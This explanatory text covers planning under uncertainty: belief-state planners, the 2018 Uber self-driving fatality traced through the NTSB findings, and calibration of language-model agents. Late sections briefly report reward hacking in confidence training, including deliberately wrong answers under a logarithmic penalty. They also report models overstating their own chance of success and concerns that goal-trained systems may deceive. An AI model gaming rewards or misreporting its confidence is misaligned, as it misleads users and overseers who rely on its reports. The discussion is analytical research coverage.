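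Other planners approximate the beliefs. *REBA* (2026) describes some that calculate values for a limited set of representative belief states, and others that compress beliefs into fewer numbers. A third approach, described in *Tru-POMDP* (2025), searches from the current belief while the agent is acting. The planner simulates a tree of future actions and observations, carries out only the best next action, and repeats the search after the next observation. The paper also notes that someone must specify every possible state, action and observation in advance.

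Researchers still have to decide how much uncertainty to keep in these simulated futures. The method in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) represents the current belief by a sample of possible states, but looks ahead from each state separately instead of simulating future beliefs. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) tests planners on a simulated robot that searches rooms for victims. The planners sample part of the belief and calculate the rest exactly, which makes the belief more accurate. One version, which still drew random samples from the exact part during planning, found all the victims but made unnecessary detours. Another, which also used the exact calculation to evaluate plans, took more direct routes. The paper concludes that a more accurate belief is not enough unless the planner uses it well.

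Another approach takes less computation because it still predicts future beliefs but simulates only one future. The planner in *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) assumes that the agent is in the most likely state and will receive the most likely observation, and makes a new plan if the observation is different. Unlike QMDP, a planner of this kind updates its belief within the plan, so it can plan for the agent to visit the light to find out its own location. However, assuming the most likely outcome may lead the planner to replan many times, or to get stuck and never find a valid plan.

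The paper proves that this cannot happen in a *static search*, where the agent always knows its own position and its actions never change the hidden facts. The proof requires that the agent can always make a new plan, and that each plan covers places the agent has not yet ruled out, which together held at least a fixed share of the original probability. If a cup is equally likely to be in any of ten cupboards and the robot checks at least one new cupboard per plan, it needs at most ten plans. The theorem guarantees that the robot will resolve its uncertainty, but not that it will search in a good order. It also doesn't apply if the robot is looking for a cat, which might move into a cupboard the robot has already checked.

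## The 2018 Uber test-car collision: uncertainty lost between perception and planning

A planner that works from a belief state needs a source of probabilities. In a self-driving car, that source is usually the perception system, which turns sensor data into a list of objects. If the list gives the planner only "bicycle, in the left lane", the planner cannot account for the chance that the object is something else or will leave the lane.

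On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and reconstructed the last seconds from the car's recorded data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was driving itself at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and the woman was crossing from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

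### The last six seconds

The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until it hit her, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, a laser scanner) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
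| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency for the first time. It then held off braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

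### How a new label erased her movement

The system used an object's class and its tracking history, the places where the sensors had already detected it, to predict where it would go. Each class had typical goals. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along the lane. The system generated several possible paths for an object, but based them all on one class.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that when the system changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history. It also assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", treating them as stationary and ignoring them unless they were directly in the car's path. So each time the label changed, the system lost the evidence that the pedestrian was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

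That evidence was good enough to predict when the pedestrian would enter the car's lane, using only two positions and a straight line. She was about 10 feet from the median when the radar first detected her. In the next 1.7 seconds, she covered about 10 feet and had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the median. This was 3.9 seconds before impact. At that pace, she would cross the 13.6-foot lane and enter the car's lane about 2.3 seconds later, or 1.6 seconds before impact, which almost exactly matches what happened.

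The car was still 243 feet away at that point. Its software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. Within those limits, the car needed about 135 feet to stop from 44 mph, so a correct prediction at 3.9 seconds would have left enough room to stop without emergency braking.

The ontology also gave pedestrians no goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. The system might still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's speed and direction, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

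### The one-second delay

The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take harder or more sudden braking than its limits allowed. When it detected one, it suppressed braking for one second, during which it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

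If the car could still avoid the collision after the delay, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. Otherwise, it only slowed gradually and sounded the alert.

Checking a hazard, like inspecting the bridge, is worthwhile only if the agent can still act on the answer. Here, the delay used up one of the 1.2 seconds left, and the car travelled about 60 feet in that second. The rule for what to do after the delay had a different fault. It considered only whether the car could avoid a collision, so it gave no value to hitting someone more slowly.

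The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The Volvo system braked 1.4 seconds before the time of the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system had detected the emergency. It avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In a British test with a real car and a moving dummy, the Volvo system also avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. So even with a late prediction, the woman might have survived if the car had braked at once.

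### Keeping several hypotheses

The NTSB did not analyse the crash as a loss of probabilities between perception and planning. *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) comes closer to that interpretation, arguing that the car had no adequate mechanism for handling uncertainty from inaccurate sensor data. The system's changing labels for the woman it hit support this argument. However, the paper's account of the sensors agreeing too late that she was a pedestrian is wrong, because the system never classified her as one.

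Engineers already had methods for keeping several interpretations open. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion* (2021) reviews some of them, including *multiple hypothesis tracking*. When a sensor reading could belong to more than one object, this method keeps several explanations with their probabilities and drops those that later readings make very unlikely. At Tempe, one hypothesis would have been that the new "bicycle" was the earlier "vehicle", which had been moving sideways all along, and another that it was a separate object. The tracker in *Generic Tracking and Probabilistic Prediction Framework and Its Application in Autonomous Driving* (2019) keeps a distribution that can have several peaks, so it can represent quite different possibilities and doesn't have to match each reading to one object.

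In an invented example of how a planner could use such information, the tracker gives each class a probability, and the planner has an estimate of how often objects of that class cross into the car's lane.

| Class | Probability | Chance of crossing if it is this class | Contribution to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Bicycle | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Other | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
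| Pedestrian | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 6.5% |

Suppose a collision has a loss of 1,000, while slowing down early has a loss of 5 and prevents the collision. Carrying on has an expected loss of 65, so the car should slow down. Most of that expected loss comes from the pedestrian class, even though it is far from the most probable class. If the planner receives only the label "vehicle" and assumes that vehicles stay in their lanes, it calculates no risk and carries on.

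If the tracking history shows sideways movement that is 20 times as likely for an object that is crossing as for one that isn't, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that the object is crossing from 6.5% to about 58%. A planner that used only the label "vehicle", with its 1% chance of crossing, would still reach about 17% after taking the movement into account, which is more than enough reason to slow down. On these numbers, the discarded history matters more than the missing class probabilities. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) also traces the wrong prediction to the discarded history, but adds that the planner may not have been ready for jaywalkers either.

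### What probabilities would not have fixed

Probabilities cannot make up for an outcome the designers left out. If every class had a zero chance of crossing, the estimated risk would stay at zero even after the sideways movement, because 20 times zero is zero. The designers would still have had to include crossing away from a crosswalk among the things a pedestrian might do.

The planner would also need reasonably accurate probabilities. With the losses above, it should slow down whenever the risk exceeds 0.5%, so a tracker that reported 1% for every parked car would make it slow down for all of them. Needless braking is dangerous too. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The records do not show how many of these followed unnecessary braking, but the rear-end collisions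 make Uber's concern about false alarms understandable.

The NTSB, however, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards where she had put it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and up about 1 second before. An attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

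The NTSB listed three failings by Uber's division as contributing factors. The division had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, supervised its operators poorly, and did too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Some months before the crash, the company had also gone from two operators per car to one. The other contributing factors were the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB also found that the software had failed to classify her and predict her path, and that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from this limitation, but it did not include the software's failure in its statement of probable cause. With a better interface between perception and planning, the operator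 would have been just as distracted, but she might not have needed to intervene.

### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even if this would only make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Each car again had two operators, and a camera system sounded a chime if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

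Uber ran the new software on a simulation of the crash and reported that it classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid her. Because the software included other changes, the simulation doesn't show how much each one helped. But the repairs to path prediction that the NTSB describes don't require the perception system to pass probabilities to the planner. Designers could make them in a system that still gave each object a single class.

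A later crash involved a similar loss of information. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) analyses a collision in which another car struck a pedestrian and a driverless Cruise taxi then hit and dragged her. At 4.8 seconds before the taxi hit her, its predictions for the other car and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not account for that possibility. It stopped tracking her 2 seconds before impact, and afterwards classified and tracked her only intermittently. Better probabilities for each path would not have been enough, because the system also had to account for what would happen if the paths met.

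### Passing uncertainty to the planner

Uber's use of a single class was common. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that perception systems typically pass on only an object's most likely class, even when they have calculated a probability for every class. The paper calls this an assumption of certainty equivalence. The proofs that justify certainty equivalence in feedback control don't apply here, because a class label is not a mean and the loss from a collision is not quadratic.

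In driving data released by Lyft, they found that the class assigned to 2.1% of tracked objects changed during observation. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1–3% of these cases, so the errors were not just momentary. Their method adds the full set of class probabilities to each object's position and speed before predicting its path. This improved predictions when the class was uncertain, without reducing overall accuracy.

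But the Lyft classifier was badly overconfident. It nearly always gave one class a probability close to 100%, even for objects whose class later changed. Such probabilities give a planner little more than the label, so Ivanovic and colleagues collected new data in Tokyo with less certain classifications.

Later research has passed perception uncertainty on to the planner. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two systems that passed on different amounts of it. In simulations where the car's actions affected what happened next, the system that passed on uncertainty coped better with complex situations. They also warn that such planners may be sensitive to poor calibration. *SUPER-AD* (2025) turns uncertainty about what the cameras show into a map of how safe each area is to drive on, then uses the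 map to score possible paths. As the uncertainty approaches its maximum, the safety score moves towards a neutral 0.5.

These research systems don't show what commercial fleets do. The survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that even in research, most methods still assume an object's past track contains no errors.

Passing every uncertainty to the planner may not be the best use of a car's limited computing time. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) proposes judging an uncertainty by whether resolving it would change the plan, the same test that gives an observation its value. At Tempe, the right plan depended on whether the object in the next lane was moving sideways. If it was going to stay in that lane, it would have made little difference whether it was a car or a bicycle.

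## Language-model agents: confidence calibrated after training or trained for

A large language model already produces probabilities. It generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are about text, but an agent deciding whether to delete a file needs the probability that somebody still uses the file.

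A *language-model agent* is a program that gives a language model a task, carries out the actions the model writes, such as running code or moving a robot arm, and feeds the results back. The simplest agents carry out whatever the model writes, so any uncertainty about the action is lost, much as it was in Uber's test car. A developer can preserve this uncertainty by extracting probabilities from the finished model or by training the model to supply them.

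A language model's token probabilities are often well calibrated after *pretraining*, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its penalty at each step is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. If the model were overconfident across the board, less extreme probabilities would lower the penalty, so training tends to remove the overconfidence. Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the model towards outputs that earn a high reward, which does not protect calibration in this way. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in the paper, show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

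### Getting probabilities out of a finished model

A sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is a poor measure of confidence in a plan. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a plan of five tokens gets 0.33 and an equally sensible plan of ten tokens gets 0.11. Different wordings of the same plan also split the probability between them. Developers can avoid both problems by labelling the possible plans A, B, C and D and using only the probability of each letter.

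They can also prompt the model to write down its confidence as a number. This works even when a company keeps the token probabilities private, but the number is just more generated text and may have little to do with what the model does next. A third method is to run the model repeatedly and count how often each answer appears. If 14 of 20 runs produce the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 70%, but this takes 20 times as much computation as a single run.

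If the resulting numbers are badly calibrated, an engineer can correct them with *temperature scaling*, which Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017. A network first computes a score for each option, called a *logit*, and then converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*), summed over the options *j*.

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. The engineer chooses the value of *T* that best fits a set of examples with known answers, and leaves the rest of the network alone. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the effect of raising *T* from 1 to 2 is as follows:

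| Option | Logit | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

Changing the temperature doesn't change the ranking, so an agent that always takes the top option will behave as before, but one that weighs expected losses may act differently. Suppose the third option is that a file is still in use, deleting it would then mean a loss of 100, and making a backup first counts as a loss of 10. At *T* = 1, the expected loss from deleting the file without a backup is 9, so the agent should delete it without one. At *T* = 2, the expected loss is about 19, so the agent should make the backup first.

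### KnowNo, a robot that asks for help

Ren, Dixit and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind (2023) used a different correction, *conformal prediction*, which produces a set of options instead of a better-calibrated confidence score. *Robots That Ask For Help* illustrates their system, KnowNo, with a kitchen robot that is told to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

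1. A language model receives a written list of the objects and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The program adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model's probability for each letter becomes that option's score.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a fixed threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

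The engineer sets the threshold using 400 practice scenarios in which people have marked the correct option. For a target of 85% success, the engineer ranks the model's scores for the correct options from highest to lowest and uses the 341st as the threshold. When the correct option's score from a new scenario of the same kind is added to the ranking, it is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions. The correct option therefore reaches the threshold with a probability of at least 341/401, or just over 85%.

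If the threshold is 0.2 and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.3, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.9, the robot acts. The proof does not require the scores to be calibrated. A worse model only lowers the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

If the person always picks the correct option when it is in the set, the robot's plan fails only when the set leaves that option out. Ren and colleagues also tighten the threshold slightly to be 99% confident that the success rate will meet the target with the particular 400 scenarios they collected.

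"Robots That Ask For Help" tests KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food in several steps, following a person's partly unknown preferences, and the other worked in an office kitchen. The paper compares KnowNo with a simpler method tuned to match its rate of correct plans. The simpler method adds options in order of score until their total score passes a set level.

| Task and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | How often it asked |
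|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler method | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asks | – | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler method | – | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asks | – | 62% | 51% | Never |

So an addition to a finished model did what its designers promised, with no retraining. But the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model in the kitchen task with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot would have had to ask for help in 86% of tasks.

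The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because the guarantee covers just the plan. It holds only if the written description of the scene is right and the robot can physically carry out its decisions. New scenarios must also come from the same source as the practice ones, so a threshold set in one kitchen may be wrong in a workshop.

A further limitation, which matters more for planning, is that the 85% is an average over scenarios. If a tenth of them involve metal in a microwave, the robot could get every one of those wrong, succeed in about 94.4% of the others, and still meet its target. The threshold, like Goldman and Boddy's ε, also ignores how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble a question causes. A designer could set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but would first have to know which tasks those are.

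Later work kept the basic method but applied it differently. In *Explore until Confident* (2024), Ren and other colleagues used conformal prediction to decide when a robot looking around a building had seen enough to answer a question. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fisac tried to reduce unnecessary questions by having the language model use stored examples to reason about an instruction's ambiguity before KnowNo's threshold was applied.

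### Ten reliable steps

An agent's chance of completing a task depends on how failures at different steps are related, as well as on how likely each step is to fail. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent's confidence of 95% in each is perfectly calibrated. If failures are independent, the agent completes all ten steps with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the steps all succeed or fail together, because one misunderstanding would ruin every step, the probability is 95%. If no two failures occur in the same task, it is 50%.

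Whether failures are independent also affects how confident the agent should be partway through the task. After five successes, the chance of completing the rest is 77% if failures are independent and 100% if the steps succeed or fail together. An agent with calibrated confidence in each step therefore still needs to know whether the failures are linked, just as the skier in Goldman and Boddy's example needed to know that one blizzard could block both mountain roads.

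Ren and colleagues avoid this question by calibrating whole tasks. For each practice task, they record the lowest score that any correct step received, and they set the threshold so that this lowest score reaches it in, say, 95% of tasks. If the lowest score reaches the threshold, so do all the others, however the failures are related. This suits a robot that repeats similar short tasks, and labelling 400 of them took about four hours. It seems harder to apply to an agent that spends a day on a software project, since few developers have hundreds of comparable projects with every correct step marked.

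### Are the models' own estimates any good?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to predict their own success before starting a task. On 1,140 short Python problems, every model overestimated how many it would solve, though most gave higher estimates to problems they could solve than to those they couldn't. Larger and newer models were generally no better at this, except within Anthropic's Claude family.

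In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could solve half of them. At an estimated 80% chance of success, the expected profit is 60 cents per contract, so a model with that estimate accepts each one and breaks even on average. GPT-4.1 kept accepting contracts even when its context included its earlier failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the contracts and made a profit.

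Barkan and colleagues found that all the models' decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility, given the probabilities they stated. This suggests that the models chose badly because their probabilities were inaccurate, and that better probabilities would lead to better choices. But the researchers inferred each model's utilities from the same decisions. Claude Sonnet 3.5's stated confidence fell much less than its willingness to accept contracts. They interpreted this as risk aversion, but the model may instead have learned something from its failures that its stated confidence did not reflect.

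The third experiment was closer to what agents do in practice. Ten models fixed bugs in real software, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and estimated their chance of success after every call. Only four models became significantly better at telling success from failure as they worked, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. The most recent models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not hold for their successors.

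### Whether the numbers guide the choices

A probability that plays no part in a decision is of little use for checking that decision. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test of whether a probability plays a part in an agent's decision. The test doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities.

Researchers described patients to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and asked each model for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has worked out about the patient, then someone who knows that probability should learn nothing more about the patient's true condition from the model's decision. For example, among patients given a 30% probability of disease, those the model diagnosed should be no more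 likely to have the disease than those for whom it ruled the disease out.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test. Predicting the disease from both the model's decision and its stated probability, rather than from the probability alone, reduced the error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and 15% for Llama. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not solve the problem, because it changes every "30%" to the same new number, even for patients about whom the model made different decisions.

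The models did better on a second test, which checked whether their choices moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Only one of the 16 combinations clearly failed. So the stated probabilities were incomplete but still informative, especially for the stronger models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for a single degree of belief that would explain a model's answers to different questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 questions, three about probability and 13 that required a decision. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, the same choices are correct whether a model is told to act when the probability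 exceeds one third, offered a bet that wins 2 or loses 1, or told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

For the most capable models, one number inferred from some of a model's answers predicted its other answers well. It ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. A single stated probability did over 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the other answers. Weaker models were less predictable and often required a higher probability when the question was about a bet.

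This is good evidence for the behavioural claim that one can describe such a model as having a degree of belief and acting on it. As with other beliefs inferred from an agent's choices, it doesn't show that the model calculates with that number. The belief also isn't very stable. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times before stating a probability, and about half the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. An agent planning from such a belief could choose differently on a second run with the same evidence.

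Beliefs can also guide choices consistently and still break the laws of probability. If 30% of patients smoke, and the risk of a disease is 20% for smokers and 10% for others, the overall risk must be 13%. When Yamin and colleagues asked language models for such figures separately, the answers were much less consistent with one another than those of a simple statistical predictor. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation but often contradict themselves across several. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier findings that larger models break logical and probabilistic rules less often than smaller ones.

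Updating on evidence seems to be harder. If an agent follows Bayes' theorem, the average of its possible future opinions, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, equals its current opinion. For example, if it gives the next coin toss a 60% chance of heads, and would move to 70% after seeing heads and 45% after tails, the average is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts a 2024 study by Fabian Falck and colleagues in which language models broke this rule on simple artificial data. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models on the game of Twenty Questions and on an invented problem about proteins. When the models did not reason first, they failed to update accurately, even where a short formula gives the answer, and did worse at the tasks as a result.

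Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that had to fetch a key and reach a goal on a grid. Over 3,194 decisions, they used the network's internal activity, rather than its written output, to estimate where the agent "believed" it was, and its past moves to estimate which positions it preferred. They then measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move given that belief. Reasoning cut this loss by 43%, although the estimated belief became less certain. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though its output correctly stated that the way was blocked.

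If this is right, a better belief state would not be enough, because the agent doesn't always use the one it has. The measurement is rough, though. With four moves to choose from, guessing would predict the agent's move 25% of the time, and the estimated preferences predicted it 29% of the time before reasoning and 45% after. Some of the apparent gap may come from errors in those estimates.

### How scoring rewards guessing

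Kalai and colleagues trace much of the overconfidence to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing, so developers who train for high scores end up training models to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the other gave only partial credit.

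They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question, deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, and giving 0 for "I don't know". With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. The table gives the expected score for answering.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Target 50% (penalty 1) | Target 90% (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
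| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A model should answer when its expected score is above 0, which is exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the target. This is the same calculation as in the bridge example, with the penalty in place of the loss from a collapse. The target changes from question to question, so one fixed threshold would not be enough.

The argument about incentives is convincing, because abstaining never raises a test-taker's expected score. It is less clear how much of the problem new scoring would solve. Kalai and colleagues want to change the benchmarks that companies already compete on, which requires those companies to agree. They also concede that penalties matching real harms are impractical, because harms differ between users and applications.

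### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the incentive into training itself. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model reason, answer, and then state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

*R* = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have long used. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, and it then equals *p*². An answer that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.49 with an honest confidence of 0.7, but only 0.40 with a confidence of 1. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

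Not every scoring rule has this second property. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They compared RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning and with several ways of adding confidence estimates to the ordinary model after training. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

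| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, familiar questions | Discrimination, familiar | Calibration error, new kinds of question | Discrimination, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model's stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Simple probe of the network's activity | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Second model trained to judge answers | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
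| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

This is the most direct comparison so far of confidence added after training with confidence trained in. On familiar questions, adding it afterward works nearly as well. The second model comes close to RLCR, and the token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR does. These probabilities are far too high, because the model has usually settled on an answer while reasoning, but an engineer could correct much of the excess by rescaling them.

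RLCR has a clearer advantage on six other sets of questions, where the second model's discrimination drops to 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest that the advantage may arise because one network does both jobs, or because the model reasons about its uncertainty in words, but they haven't established which. RLCR had little effect on accuracy, which was 62.1% on familiar questions, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training.

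The improvement is also smaller than the drop from 0.37 to 0.03 suggests. A model that is right 62% of the time could write "62%" after every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but readers couldn't use that number to tell which answers to trust. Its average Brier score, where lower is better, would be about 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. On new kinds of question, RLCR's confidence was still wrong by 21 percentage points on average.

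A single confidence also doesn't give a planner a belief state. If a medical agent answers with 70% confidence that a patient has a particular infection, the right drug may depend on what makes up the other 30%. MYCIN's list of candidate organisms had faults, but doctors could see from it what else to treat for.

Rewards of this kind can also go wrong in training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) generalises Damani and colleagues' reward so that the amount given for a correct answer varies with the stated confidence, and reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing what the designer wanted, as the model with the logarithmic penalty would if it gave wrong answers on purpose. *RL-ARC* (2026) changes what the reward applies to, keeping the Brier score but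 also using the confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

### Scientist AI

RLCR adds a confidence estimate to a system whose main purpose is still to answer or act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed starting with probabilities instead. Their *Scientist AI* would learn to explain the world with explicit probabilities and would have no goals of its own. Its *world model* would generate theories that could explain the available data and weight them by probability. An *inference machine* would then answer questions by averaging over those theories.

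One proposed use is to check the actions of a separate agent. Suppose three theories about a power grid have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and under them an action has a 0%, 1% and 60% chance, respectively, of causing a blackout. The average risk is 0.25 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.25%. If the maximum allowed risk is 1%, the system blocks the action. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would calculate no risk and allow the action.

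Bengio and colleagues propose the design mainly for safety. They worry that training a very capable system to achieve goals or please people could give it reasons to deceive them. They think a system trained only to estimate probabilities would gain nothing from a false answer. They also expect such a system's estimates to approach the correct Bayesian ones as it gets more computing power.

The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not test a working Scientist AI, so it isn't known whether its probabilities would be better than those of a model trained with a method like RLCR. They might not be, because a neural network would have to approximate the average over theories, as exact inference can be intractable even in a belief network, and its errors could be largest in unfamiliar situations, where a check matters most. The system also cannot give weight to a theory it never generates, so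 if none of its theories allowed a blackout, it would estimate the risk as 0.

It is also unclear how long such a system would remain without goals in practice. Anyone could ask it which action is most likely to achieve some aim, take that action, and ask again. A short program could automate this, creating an agent that plans with a probabilistic world model. Bengio and colleagues' safety case therefore depends on both who controls the system and how well it represents uncertainty.
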